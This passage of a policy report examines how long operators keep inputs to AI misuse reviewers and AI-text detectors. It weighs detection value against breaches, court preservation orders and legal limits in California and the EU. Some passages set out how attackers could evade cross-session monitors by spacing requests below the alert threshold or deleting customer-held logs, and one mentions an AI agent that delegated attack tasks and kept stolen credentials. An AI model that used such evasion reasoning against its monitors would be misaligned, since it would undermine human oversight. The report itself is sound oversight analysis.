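An operator could detect some of this misuse without storing the text of requests. A count of flags per account would reveal hundreds of variations on one forbidden request. The times and volumes of requests might reveal a stolen key. A short list of topics for each account might even be enough to detect the misuse in Houze's example. But the operator has to choose the topics in advance, and might not have one for a new type of attack. If it stores the text, it can write a new classifier and run it on last month's requests. Text also lets somebody check whether a suspicious-looking account belonged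 to a security professional, which the topic list alone can't settle.

The AI lab doesn't have to hold the text either. *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) separates whether a mandatory copy exists from where it is kept. Anthropic's argument in June supported keeping a copy somewhere, but its rule required that Anthropic or a cloud provider hold it. This was perhaps a reasonable stopgap, since the company had no customer-held alternative ready, but the regulated firms objected most strongly to that part of the rule.

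The length of storage is harder to justify. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic argues for keeping data "for a meaningful period of time" but doesn't show why that should be 30 days. Douglas wrote in his post that unusual activity is much easier to detect over "hours or days of behaviour", which would support a window of perhaps a week.

A longer window does make evasion slower. Suppose the reviewer needs to see five related requests before it raises an alert, and an attacker who needs 20 requests spaces them evenly to stay under that number. With a window of $W$ days, the gaps have to be longer than $W/4$, so the whole campaign takes more than

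$$19 \times \frac{W}{4} \text{ days}.$$

That is nearly five days for a one-day window, 33 days for a seven-day window and 142 days for a 30-day window. A delay like that could help a lot against an attacker in a hurry, such as a thief whose stolen key may stop working at any moment, but would matter less to a patient attacker. Neither lab has published such a comparison, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the length of the window its reviewer uses.

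Anthropic's conduct also suggests that it can manage for some time without the stored text. Only weeks after calling storage for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 essential, it let eligible customers use them with ZDR from 1 September until the new system was ready. It later extended this to Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. Anthropic limited the option mainly to customers' internal business applications and kept the right to withdraw it, including in response to misuse. It may have judged that approved customers were unlikely to be the source of an attack. If so, the case for storage is weaker for the organisations that the rule affected, since they were the ones that already had ZDR.

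Stolen credentials are a reason to monitor even approved customers, because the person using an account may not be the customer who was approved. Anthropic reports that some of the misuse it has seen involved business customers' credentials.

### Evidence that it works

The labs have published examples, but neither their announcements nor their public help pages on the two systems give a detection rate. Anthropic refers to "substantial evidence" of attempted misuse over several months but gives no count. Pogorelec mentions a more specific case from Anthropic's September threat report, an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. This case shows that campaigns across sessions happen, but not that screening each request separately would have missed this one, or that the attackers had an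 account with ZDR.

Anthropic is well placed to measure the benefit because, since June, it has had 30 days of text from the customers who accepted the rule. It could run its reviewer over that text, count the real campaigns that the single-request classifiers missed, and then do the same with windows of seven days and one day. It could publish the counts without releasing any conversations.

It would need to publish the false alarms as well. If a customer's security team reviewed 500 cases in a month and 10 were real, it would have spent most of its review time on innocent employees. Customers now review the cases themselves, so they are collecting the information needed to calculate what share are real. Neither lab has announced plans to collect those results from them.

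Estimating the number of missed campaigns would be even harder. Moderators can estimate how many harmful posts they miss by labeling a random sample, but nobody can label a random request as part of a campaign without finding the other requests. The labs could plant invented campaigns in the traffic and count how many the reviewer finds, although real attackers may behave differently from the people who write the tests.

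### What an auditor loses

An outside auditor checking an AI lab's safety monitoring would normally ask the lab for a sample of alerts and the text behind them. When customers hold the logs, the lab has no text to give. On 16 November OpenAI announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would begin assessing its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). For customers on Private Safety Processing, these assessors could examine the reviewing program and test it on invented misuse campaigns. But they would have to ask each customer to find out whether last month's alerts were correct, and the records expire after 30 days.

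Customers would not share a representative sample either. Suppose OpenAI receives 200 alerts, and customers appeal the 30 they think are wrong by sending in the text. An auditor who found that 25 of the 30 were wrong would know almost nothing about the other 170. Some of those customers may have found real misuse and fixed it quietly, and others may never have opened the alert. Similarly, teachers complained to Turnitin about false flags but seldom about missed AI essays.

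However, when customers hold the logs, the company under scrutiny no longer holds all the evidence, as it ordinarily does. If OpenAI suspends a hospital's account, the hospital has the exchanges and can show them to a regulator or an independent expert without OpenAI's permission. Gogia describes this as a difference in custody, where the customer holds the case and the vendor holds the alert. He also warns that Private Safety Processing is not a forensic record, and notes that OpenAI does not claim it is. The customer now has to preserve evidence for an investigation.

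Individual employees gain much less from this. If an engineer at a bank asks about remote access and the reviewer opens a Safety Case, her employer receives the case and can read her conversations. She can contest it only through the bank. She is in a similar position to an accused student, because her employer holds the record and can punish her. But the bank's security team at least has the text and a good chance of knowing why she asked.

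### When the customer is the one misusing the model

Both systems work best when the customer is the victim. A company whose key was stolen wants to find the thief and has good reason to read its alerts promptly. Even then, it should keep its logs where the stolen credentials don't give access, because a thief who can also get into the company's cloud account might be able to delete them.

A customer that is itself misusing the model has an incentive to hide the evidence. It holds the text and the keys, and it learns from an alert that the reviewer has noticed. Convective reports that OpenAI requires customers not to delete records early, but a customer that controls the storage could do so anyway. OpenAI's index might then point to a missing record, which would be suspicious but would not restore the text.

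OpenAI has some protection because it receives the category and severity of each alert whether or not the customer cooperates, and it can suspend an account on that basis. Its right to withdraw zero data retention and have staff read flagged content would help less, because it has to give written notice first, and a dishonest customer could stop the misuse before OpenAI had collected any content.

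Anthropic's system, as the company describes it, relies more on the customer. The flags go to the customer's staff, and the announcement does not mention a copy or a summary for Anthropic. If the reviewer detects a campaign that the customer's own managers ordered, the case goes to those managers' security team. Anthropic would have to catch the campaign through its real-time classifiers, which it considers insufficient against such attacks. Reporting the category and severity of each case to Anthropic, as OpenAI's system does for OpenAI, would reduce this gap without exposing any text.

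Requiring approval for ZDR reduces the risk in both systems, because a criminal group would find it harder to qualify than to open an ordinary account. Risk remains, though, because some companies that build products on Claude may offer the interim ZDR option to their own business customers, and the person misusing the model may then be two steps away from anyone Anthropic has checked.

A company may also want to hide harm it didn't intend. The Stack gives hacking another company as an example of the misuse that Anthropic's systems monitor for. If a retailer's AI agent broke into a supplier's database while trying to finish a task, the reviewer might open a Safety Case within hours. The retailer would have the case and the conversations, but it would also have a good commercial reason to keep quiet, and the supplier might not know that any record existed.

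## How stored inputs can cause harm

If the retailer's AI agent did break into the supplier's database, the conversations in the retailer's log could prove it. The log would also contain everything else the retailer's staff typed that month, which a thief, a curious colleague or an opposing lawyer might read.

Detector inputs are riskier to store than most business records. Someone other than the author often submits them, as Newby's professor did, so the author may not know which companies have a copy. Many are drafts, private messages or photographs that nobody meant to publish, and the log marks some of them as suspect. A stolen essay might embarrass its author a little, but one with a score of 100% beside his name looks like proof of cheating, and whoever reads it is unlikely to see any ruling that later annulled the finding against him.

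Wrong flags add to the harm if stored records leak. In Schnell's example where 1% of essays are AI-written, people wrote 495 of the 590 essays that the detector flagged. If somebody published the names of everyone flagged, 84% of those listed would be innocent. A school or employer that found the list could not tell who was innocent, but might still use it as a blacklist.

### How much a log exposes

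The size of a log that an operator clears on a fixed schedule is

$$\text{stored items} = \text{daily inputs} \times \text{days kept}.$$

A detector that checks 1 million items a day stores 30 million if it keeps them for 30 days and 365 million if it keeps them for a year. Storing only one item in a hundred reduces the 30-day total to 300,000.

The formula assumes that the operator deletes every copy on time. The maths-learning platform Mathspace evidently did not. eSecurity Planet's *Mathspace Breach Exposes Data of 1.08 Million in Australia, New Zealand* reports that the stolen data included details of former users because their old account records were still in a separate reporting database. Detector operators also tend to have such copies, for example in a database where engineers study the scores.

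### Breaches

Originality.ai, which sells one of the detectors that Jabarian and Imas tested, also makes a WordPress plugin. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-10901* (2025), an entry in a Spanish government institute's catalogue of software flaws, the plugin failed to check permissions, which let anyone with a basic subscriber account on the site read its whole log. The log could include post titles and scan scores. The entry rates the flaw as medium severity and does not report any theft of data. But a title and a score are enough to accuse a writer, so a breach can cause harm even when an operator keeps only verdicts, if the records can be traced to a person.

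Schools also keep records that accuse people. In 2023 a security researcher found unsecured databases belonging to Raptor Technologies, which sells safety software to schools. They contained millions of records, including information on students whom schools had flagged as threats. In March 2026 a hacker said they had copied confidential tips from P3 Global Intel, a tip line whose owner, Navigate360, says 30,000 schools use it. TechRepublic's *Millions of Anonymous Student and Crime Tips Exposed in Major Data Breach* (2026) puts the number of tips in the millions. Navigate360 had not confirmed the breach when Langreo and Prothero wrote *A Potential Breach of an Anonymous Tip App* (2026), though early reports suggested the hacker's claims were genuine.

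A tip resembles a detector input in that one student writes about another, who probably doesn't know, and the record identifies that student as a possible danger. David Riedman, who runs a database of school shootings, told Langreo and Prothero that exposing the tip could hurt both students, since the one who sent it might face retaliation.

Hackers can also reach student writing. On 29 April 2026 a group called ShinyHunters broke into Canvas, the platform on which many schools and universities run their courses. The attackers obtained email addresses, student ID numbers and messages, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *ShinyHunters Hit Instructure Downs Canvas Learning Management System* (2026). Instructure, the company that runs Canvas, revoked their access, then found more unauthorised activity on 7 May and took the platform offline during exam season. Four days later it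 confirmed that it had reached an agreement with the attackers, though a company cannot verify that thieves have kept no copy. Some courses also use Canvas to collect final papers (Education Week, 2026), which universities run through detectors.

An intruder who stays for several days collects more than the formula suggests. If a detector receives $N$ inputs a day and keeps them for $R$ days, someone who has access for $d$ days can copy

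$$N(R + d)$$

items, because new ones keep arriving. Eight days separated the two dates in the Canvas attack. At a detector with a million inputs a day, an intruder who stayed that long could copy 38 million items under a 30-day limit and 9 million under a one-day limit. Cutting retention from 30 days to one would therefore reduce the loss by about three-quarters, whereas the simpler formula suggests 97%.

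Image checkers that store uploads could also leak them, and the people pictured may never learn that someone uploaded their photos. ClarityCheck, a people-search service, told users that their reverse image searches were "private and secure". Ars Technica's *Reverse-lookup service exposed millions of photos of people's faces* (2026) reports that the service left more than 9 million image files open to the public, including photos of teenagers and children. A service that checks photos for signs of AI would have a similar collection if it kept its uploads.

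A leaked log can also help people evade the detector. If it pairs inputs with scores, it contains thousands of examples of text that gets through, and someone could study them without sending the detector any suspicious requests. The operator can repair this damage by changing the detector, but it can't undo the exposure of private text such as a diary.

### Staff and contractors

Gaggle sells moderation software that scans what students write on school laptops and accounts for signs of self-harm, bullying or violence. About 1,500 American school districts use it to monitor roughly 6 million students. When its classifier flags something, the software sends a screenshot to Gaggle's reviewers, who decide whether to alert the school. By the time a school receives an alert about a student's diary, strangers at the company have already read the page, and school staff then read it too.

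When reporters asked the school district in Vancouver, Washington, what kind of writing set off the alerts, officials sent links to the screenshots without realising that the links had no password (Bryan and Lurye, 2025, *Why does my boyfriend hit me?*). The reporters could open almost 3,500 documents with the students' names still on them. Students had written about depression, eating disorders and abuse, and at least six may have unintentionally come out to school officials.

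The harm in Vancouver came from ordinary decisions, not from hacking or misconduct by reviewers. Gaggle saved a screenshot for every alert, let anyone with the link open it without a login so that emergency contacts could read it quickly at night, and gave the district access to the files. After learning of the release, Gaggle began requiring a login after 72 hours, a change it said it had already planned. Until then, anyone with a link can still open the file.

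Many of the alerts were false alarms. One student, Bryn Foster, had to go to the principal's office because of a mildly violent scene in a short story. Nearly 2,200 students, about a tenth of the district, had alerts in a single year, and at Foster's arts school about one in four did. At that rate, you can learn very little about a student from their appearance in the log, but a stranger who read only the log would see alerts for suicide or violence beside their name.

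The same records also did some good. Counsellors used alerts to reach students in distress, and a middle school student who may have been a victim of trafficking wrote messages on a monitored account knowing that a member of staff would read them. This required someone to read what the student wrote, but it did not require Gaggle to keep the screenshot for months afterwards.

### Reuse for training or sale

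Operators also find new uses for text they have already stored. Examples include the clause on Turnitin's AI services that the University of Ottawa published and the company's own statistics. Turnitin's press release *"Responsible" Use of AI in Education is a Range* compares submissions since April 2023 with those from the three years to November 2022. The share of papers with more than 80% of their text in common with other sources fell from 6.86% to 6.16%. The comparison identifies no student and may need only stored similarity scores. But students who submitted papers in 2019 probably did not expect to contribute to a company's publicity years later.

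Training a detector on submissions can do more direct harm. Suppose an operator trains on live essays and has no labels except the old version's verdicts. Every human essay that the old version wrongly flagged is then labeled as AI writing, and the new version learns to flag people who write similarly. The Ottawa clause does not describe how Turnitin labels the essays it trains on, so this may not apply to Turnitin.

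The evidence of harm to identifiable people is weaker for reuse than for breaches. Tech Policy Press' *Unmasking EdTech's Surveillance Infrastructure in the Age of AI* warns that records stolen from PowerSchool, a company that stores data for schools, may already be part of the systems that lenders and employers use to judge people. This is plausible, but a person refused a job has almost no way to find out whether stolen records were used. Stored inputs can also be sold without a data broker, because a company that buys a detector vendor would normally acquire the vendor's stored inputs.

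### Courts and the preservation order against OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT, and other publishers have brought similar claims in the same court. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence, but OpenAI had promised users that it would remove deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, so some of that evidence was disappearing.

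Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling evidence disputes in the case, at first refused to make OpenAI keep everything. In January 2025 she asked the company whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats users had asked it to delete. By May it had not told her whether it would. On 13 May she ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

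The order used the term "output log data" but also covered what users had typed. OpenAI told customers in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that it now had to keep deleted chats and API content, including text that its moderation classifiers had scored. The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most API customers. It did not affect the Enterprise and Edu plans, or API customers with zero data retention, whose data OpenAI had not stored.

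On 3 June, OpenAI objected in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025) that the order to preserve user data threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users. Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it fair to infer that some users would want to delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. By that reasoning, a user's request to delete a chat made the chat more likely to be useful as evidence.

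OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, under terms that both sides agreed and Wang's court adopted on 9 October in its *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025). OpenAI had to go on storing what it had already set aside, except for data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to about 90 listed websites, many of them news sites, wherever the users were. The parties set no date for destroying the stored data. Later in October, OpenAI described it as user data from April to September 2025, open only to a small, audited legal and security team. The data presumably starts in April because some chats were already in their 30-day wait before deletion when Wang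 issued her order.

The order lasted 136 days. Under the same order, an operator that receives a million inputs a day and normally deletes them after 30 days would have held 166 million inputs on the last day, instead of 30 million.

### How the publishers obtained 20 million chats

The publishers also asked to read a sample of 20 million consumer ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. Anderson Kill, a law firm, notes that this sample left out deleted chats, temporary chats and Enterprise accounts. The chats the publishers obtained therefore came from conversations that users had left in their accounts, not from the store that the preservation order had created.

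OpenAI offered to search the sample of 20 million conversations and hand over only those that involved the publishers' work. On 7 November 2025 Wang (2025) ordered the company to produce all of them, with identifying details removed, by 14 November or within seven days of finishing that removal. OpenAI (2025) objected on 24 November. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Stein upheld the order in early January 2026 and rejected the company's privacy argument.

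According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), Wang had relied on three protections: the sample was small compared with OpenAI's tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would de-identify it, and a protective order limited how the lawyers could use it. She had also concluded that conversations unrelated to the publishers' articles could matter because they might bear on OpenAI's fair use defence.

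The first protection soon weakened. On 9 March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million logs from before the company began filtering out copied books and articles (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). Unless the sets overlap, the total is 108 million, more than five times the number she had treated as a safeguard. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a website that follows AI copyright cases, reports that Wang told the two sides to agree on a way to de-identify the new logs too.

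Even a sample of 20 million conversations could well include one from a particular frequent user. If OpenAI drew the sample at random from, say, 20 billion conversations, each conversation had a one in 1,000 chance of selection. Someone with 1,000 conversations in that pool would have had about a 63% chance that the publishers' lawyers received at least one.

The publishers asked for sanctions in July 2026, accusing OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and concealing its search tools (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" (World IP Review, *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*). In early November the parties were still waiting for a ruling on the main claims (Rijo (2026), *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

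A newspaper's lawsuit suspended OpenAI's usual deletion of chats, which users could not have predicted from its terms. The terms made an exception for legal requirements, as most companies' do, but few people who delete a chat will think of it. A judge can extend an operator's retention period, including a detector's, without asking the people whose text is in the log. A student who sued a university could ask a court to make Turnitin preserve its records, which might help that student while keeping thousands of other students' essays in storage. The order would only preserve records that had not already been deleted, though, and Newby sued about eight months after his professor's check.

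### Police and changing rules

Stored text can also leave the company without a court order. Gaggle may ask the police to check on a student when it judges the danger imminent and nobody at the school answers. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canada asked OpenAI to review old flagged messages under its new criteria for police referrals. That review could identify a dangerous person whom OpenAI's staff had missed. It could also lead police to visit someone whose angry message a reviewer had rightly judged harmless months earlier.

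Only stored text can be used as evidence under a rule that did not exist when the person wrote it. The longer an operator keeps flagged messages, the more often the rules will change while it has them.

### Self-censorship

After she learned about Gaggle, Zoe Reiland, a student in Owasso, Oklahoma, stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period, because she was afraid of being called to the office. "I was too scared to be curious," she told Bryan and Lurye. A counsellor in Vancouver said that students find ways around the software once they know it flags them, so those who most need help may move to places where no adult will see them.

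A single incident can also break trust. In Durham, North Carolina, a teacher promised confidentiality for an assignment on mental health, and Gaggle then alerted school officials to something a student had disclosed. A former classmate said nobody in the class, including the teacher, had known about the software. The school board voted in 2023 to stop using it. After the reported P3 breach, the school security consultant Kenneth Trump warned that students would stop sending tips if the system turned out not to be anonymous.

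These anecdotes do not show how common the effect is. Bryan and Lurye cite a 2023 study by RAND, a policy institute, that found very little evidence that software like Gaggle's either helps students or puts them at risk. The effect of storage is also hard to separate from the effect of monitoring. Reiland feared that somebody would read her searches and call her in, and she would have had the same fear if Gaggle had deleted every screenshot the next day. Deleting inputs quickly may therefore reduce the damage from a breach or a lawsuit but do little for people who already feel watched.

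The effect would matter most for chatbots, where people ask about things they would not tell anyone they know. Someone who has heard that a court released Van Rootselaar's conversations, or that lawyers received 20 million chats, might decide not to type a question about suicidal thoughts. Nobody can count the questions people did not ask, and an operator who sees fewer messages in the log could mistake the drop for a sign that the service has become safer.

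### Whether safeguards contain the harm

Operators can reduce these risks by recording each time someone opens a file, removing names and deleting inputs early. Each measure helps with some routes to harm but leaves others open.

Access logs work best against misuse by staff. An employee who knows that the system records each viewing is less likely to look up an ex-partner's messages, and an investigator can later list who read what. Anthropic describes a log of this kind for its most capable models. Access logs are much less useful against someone who doesn't come through the controlled route. ClarityCheck's files were open to the public, the Originality.ai plugin skipped the permission check, and the Vancouver links needed no login. An access log also doesn't stop a judge from ordering the company to open the files.

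De-identification would have protected the students in Vancouver considerably, because their names were on the documents. Have I Been Pwned's *KomikoAI Data Breach* reports that attackers obtained a million email addresses from KomikoAI, a service that generates comics, and that anyone could match the addresses to individual prompts. Storing the prompts separately from the email addresses would have made that leak far less harmful.

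But text can identify people by what it describes. In January 2026 Judge Wang called OpenAI's redaction of the 20 million chats "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo it and remove less, according to *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026). OpenAI had an interest in handing over as little as possible, so caution may not have been the only reason for the heavy redaction. Still, her complaint shows why redaction is difficult, since the details that make a conversation useful as evidence, such as places, employers and events, are often the ones that identify its writer.

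Even good redaction misses some identifying details at this scale. Suppose one in ten of the 20 million conversations contains something that identifies the user, and the software catches 99.9% of those. About 2,000 conversations would still identify their users, and the further 88 million logs would add about 8,800. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* objected at the time that anonymisation could not keep such chats private. Anderson Kill, more cautiously, says it is unclear how effective OpenAI's process is.

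Research on other kinds of logs suggests that records can sometimes be linked to the same person even without names. Hendel (2026), in *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs*, trained a program to judge whether two unnamed records came from the same source. Given one pair of intensive-care records from the same patient and one pair from different patients, it rated the same-patient pair as the better match 91.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using only counts of how often staff had taken each measurement, without the readings, it reached 87.9%. For students' clicks in online courses, the figure was 66.0%, and it fell to 54.2% when the program had to tell a student from similar students.

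Hendel studied numbers, not prose, and linking two records does not by itself identify anyone. With chat logs, though, linking is a large step toward identification. If a reader can tell that ten conversations came from the same person, a street in one and an employer in another may be enough to find that person. Hendel's results varied too much between kinds of data to show whether a program could link chats as reliably as hospital records.

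If a log leaks, a classmate or teacher who has a copy of an essay can search for one of its sentences and find the detector's score beside it, even if the operator has removed every name.

A short retention period protects against more routes than either of the other measures, because text that no longer exists can't leak or be handed to a court. Mathspace's former users would have been safe if the company had deleted their old records everywhere. But a short period doesn't protect against an intruder who stays for a week, a preservation order that arrives before the text is deleted, or a link that works for three days. When OpenAI was under a preservation order in 2025, it could assure API customers that the order did not affect their data only if it had never stored that data.

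## What the law requires to be kept and to be deleted

A preservation order like the one OpenAI received in 2025 binds one company until a court lifts it, whereas statutes bind every operator within their scope. Some statutes make operators keep records for a minimum period, while others limit what they can keep or for how long. A third group gives people a right to reasons, an appeal or a copy of their data without mentioning storage, although an operator that has deleted everything can do little to honor these rights. Except in California, legislators rarely had detectors in mind when they wrote these rules.

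### California's rules for detection tools

California's AI Transparency Act requires companies that make generative AI systems to give the public a free tool for checking whether their systems made or altered an image, a video or a recording. The legislature passed the Act in 2024 as SB 942, and it began to apply on 2 August 2026. Under the original wording, which FindLaw's *California Code, Business and Professions Code* (2025) reproduces, a company could not keep submitted content longer than it needed to comply with the section. It also could not collect or keep users' personal information, except the contact details of people who sent feedback and agreed to hear back.

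That wording lasted 59 days. A second bill, SB 1000, became law on 30 September and took effect immediately, according to *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. The new text, which CalMatters (2026) publishes, drops the limit on content and instead forbids a company to collect, use, keep, sell or share personal information about the tool's users, or from the content they check, "beyond what is strictly necessary to comply with this chapter".

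Morrison Foerster describes this as a broader restriction, and it does cover more ways of handling information, such as selling it. But it is looser in other respects. The old wording barred nearly all collection of users' personal information, while the new wording allows whatever is strictly necessary. A company can also apparently keep an image that contains no personal information, such as a photograph of an empty beach with the location removed and no record of who uploaded it. A portrait would nearly always count as personal information.

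Companies must still collect feedback on how well the tool works and use relevant feedback when they try to improve it. This duty is the best legal argument for keeping some inputs. If a photographer reports that the tool labelled her genuine portrait as AI-made and attaches the file, the company could argue that it has to keep the portrait until an engineer has looked at it. The argument is harder to apply to the thousands of checks that nobody complains about.

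The industry group TechNet seems to have read the bill the same way. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis for legislators, quotes TechNet's complaint that the bill restricted the operational data needed to maintain the tools and relied too heavily on user feedback. Legislators kept the "strictly necessary" limit anyway. Courts have had about two months to interpret it, so the table below gives a cautious reading, not settled law.

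| Part of the log | Can the company keep it under SB 1000? |
|---|---|
| Time of the check, tool version, file type, marks found | Yes, if the company cannot link the entry to a person |
| Image with no personal information | Apparently yes |
| Image of an identifiable person | Not after the check, except perhaps while staff deal with feedback about it |
| Fingerprint of such an image | Unclear, because anyone with a copy could match it to the person |
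| User's internet address | Perhaps briefly, to stop abuse of the tool |
| Feedback | Yes, and the company has to collect it |
| Contact details | Yes, if the user opts in, and only for contacting them |

Such a log would show how often the tool finds a mark and whether that rate changes between versions, though it would be a poor basis for measuring errors. A company that kept only impersonal images could label a sample of beaches and buildings, but it would learn little from them about how the tool performs on faces.

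A violation costs $5,000, and each day counts as a separate violation, so keeping a portrait for 30 days too long could cost $150,000. Only the state attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue, so the person in the portrait cannot sue under this Act. SB 1000 also ends any lawsuit begun before 30 September over conduct that the new wording allows.

The Act does not cover most of the detectors in the earlier disputes. It covers images, video and audio but not text, so it does not apply to Turnitin's check of an essay. It also applies only to companies that make generative AI systems, although SB 1000 removed the old threshold of a million monthly users. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms will also have to look for provenance data in the content they distribute and let users inspect it. AB 853 created these duties in 2025. AB 2713, which revised them in September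 2026, does not require a platform to keep personal information (CalMatters, 2026).

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, requires companies to mark the output of their generative systems in a way that software can detect. This duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to those already on the market since 2 December. Companies can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The Code is voluntary (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026), but the European Commission (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories to the part on marking and detection.

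Under the Code, signatories may log their models' outputs for retrieval detection, in addition to using watermarks and metadata. The first draft required logging "where necessary", but the final version made it optional, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). Any logs must contain only outputs, and users must be able to control what is stored and for how long. The Code expressly creates no general commitment to keep prompts. These limits are good for privacy, but user control weakens retrieval detection, because a student who plans to hand in a chatbot's essay can presumably switch the log off first.

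The rules are much stricter for content that people submit for checking. A signatory must delete it immediately after the check and must not keep a verbatim copy. It can keep minimal data such as traffic logs for a limited period, but only for security and to prevent abuse. Google deletes uploads to SynthID Detector and keeps a signature for 24 hours, which appears to comply if the signature serves that purpose.

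The text is not entirely consistent. One clause allows processing beyond the check if it is needed to make sure the detector works, or if users opt in to giving feedback. A later clause requires immediate deletion, with an exception only for security data. A company could probably comply with both by asking a dissatisfied user to send the file again as part of a complaint, with consent to keep it.

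Under the Code, the person who ran the check can keep a record in place of the operator's log. On request, a signatory must provide the result as a digitally signed download that includes at least a fingerprint of the content, an identifier for the detection tool and the time. If a picture editor checks a photograph in December and a politician disputes the result in March, the editor can show that this tool gave this result for this exact file, even though the company has kept nothing. The Code does not require the download to name the tool's version, which would matter if the same check gave a different result in March.

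Signatories may replace a detection tool only with one that performs at least as well and can still read older marks. A company that stops offering its own tool without a replacement has to hand it to the authorities. These duties make it much easier to repeat a check, so relatively little accountability is lost when watermark and provenance checkers delete their inputs immediately.

Statistical essay classifiers are harder to recheck, and the Code mostly does not cover them. A signatory that adds one to detect its own system's output must follow the same deletion rules, but independent vendors are not required to sign. Turnitin, GPTZero, Pangram and Copyleaks do not seem to be on the list of signatories. The main European limits on these vendors come from general privacy law.

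### Privacy law in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about an identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate's written exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are the candidate's personal data. By that reasoning, an essay with a student's name or number attached is personal data too, and so is the detector's score for it.

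Under Article 5 of the GDPR, an organisation may hold only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose (data minimisation), and may keep the data in identifiable form only for as long as that purpose requires (storage limitation). Neither principle sets a number of days. A university that keeps a disputed essay until the appeal is over has a clear purpose, but a vendor would find it much harder to justify keeping every essay for ten years in case somebody complains.

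Responsibility for the data depends on who decides why they are processed. A university that uses an outside detector normally makes that decision, so it is the controller, and the vendor is a processor acting on its instructions. Under Article 28 of the GDPR, the vendor must delete or return the data when the service ends, whichever the university chooses. A vendor that uses the submitted essays to improve its own detector probably becomes a controller for that use, because the purpose is its own, and would then need its own legal basis.

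A student can demand a copy of these data under Article 15, and the university normally has a month to answer. This right covers only data that exist at the time, so the student cannot obtain sentence scores that nobody stored. Article 18 lets students require an organisation to keep data that it no longer needs if they need the data for a legal claim. A student accused of cheating could use it to stop an administrator from erasing the essay and its report, if the request arrives before the deletion. The right to erasure in Article 17 also has an exception for legal claims, so a student's deletion request does not oblige a university to destroy its evidence.

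Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Turnitin's customers would argue that the instructor decides, but *SCHUFA* (2023), a case about a German credit agency, weakened that argument. The Court held that calculating a score can itself be the automated decision if the lender that receives it "draws strongly" on it. A university that gave a zero to every essay scoring above 80% would be in a similar position to the lender, unlike one that questioned the student and looked at drafts.

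Where Article 22 of the GDPR applies, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court held that people are also entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Operators would struggle to explain an old score without knowing which detector version and threshold produced it, so they have a strong reason to log the version, though the GDPR does not expressly require it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 and letting organisations refuse abusive access requests, so anyone relying on these rights should check the current text.

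### Six-month logs and whether student detectors need them

Article 12 of the AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, those that can seriously affect people's safety or rights, to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require both the company that supplies the system and the organisation that uses it to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

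An event log need not include the input. Article 12 specifies what a log must contain only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd. These systems must record the input data that produced a match but need not record everything they examined, even though they are in one of the Act's most sensitive categories. Reviewers can use such a log to find false matches but not missed ones.

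These duties do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744 (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*). The amendments took effect on 27 July and, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Slovenia's communications regulator gives the same date for the systems listed in the Act's Annex III (AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

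Annex III includes several uses in education, which Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces from the consolidated law. Two of them might cover a detector that checks student work: evaluating learning outcomes, and monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, interprets the rule on tests narrowly. The rule covers only systems that both monitor and detect in a controlled setting, such as a supervised exam. Checking homework or essays for plagiarism or improper collaboration falls outside the rule because students do that work unsupervised and it is checked afterwards. The draft does not mention detectors of AI writing, but the exclusion very likely covers them too because they check work in the same way.

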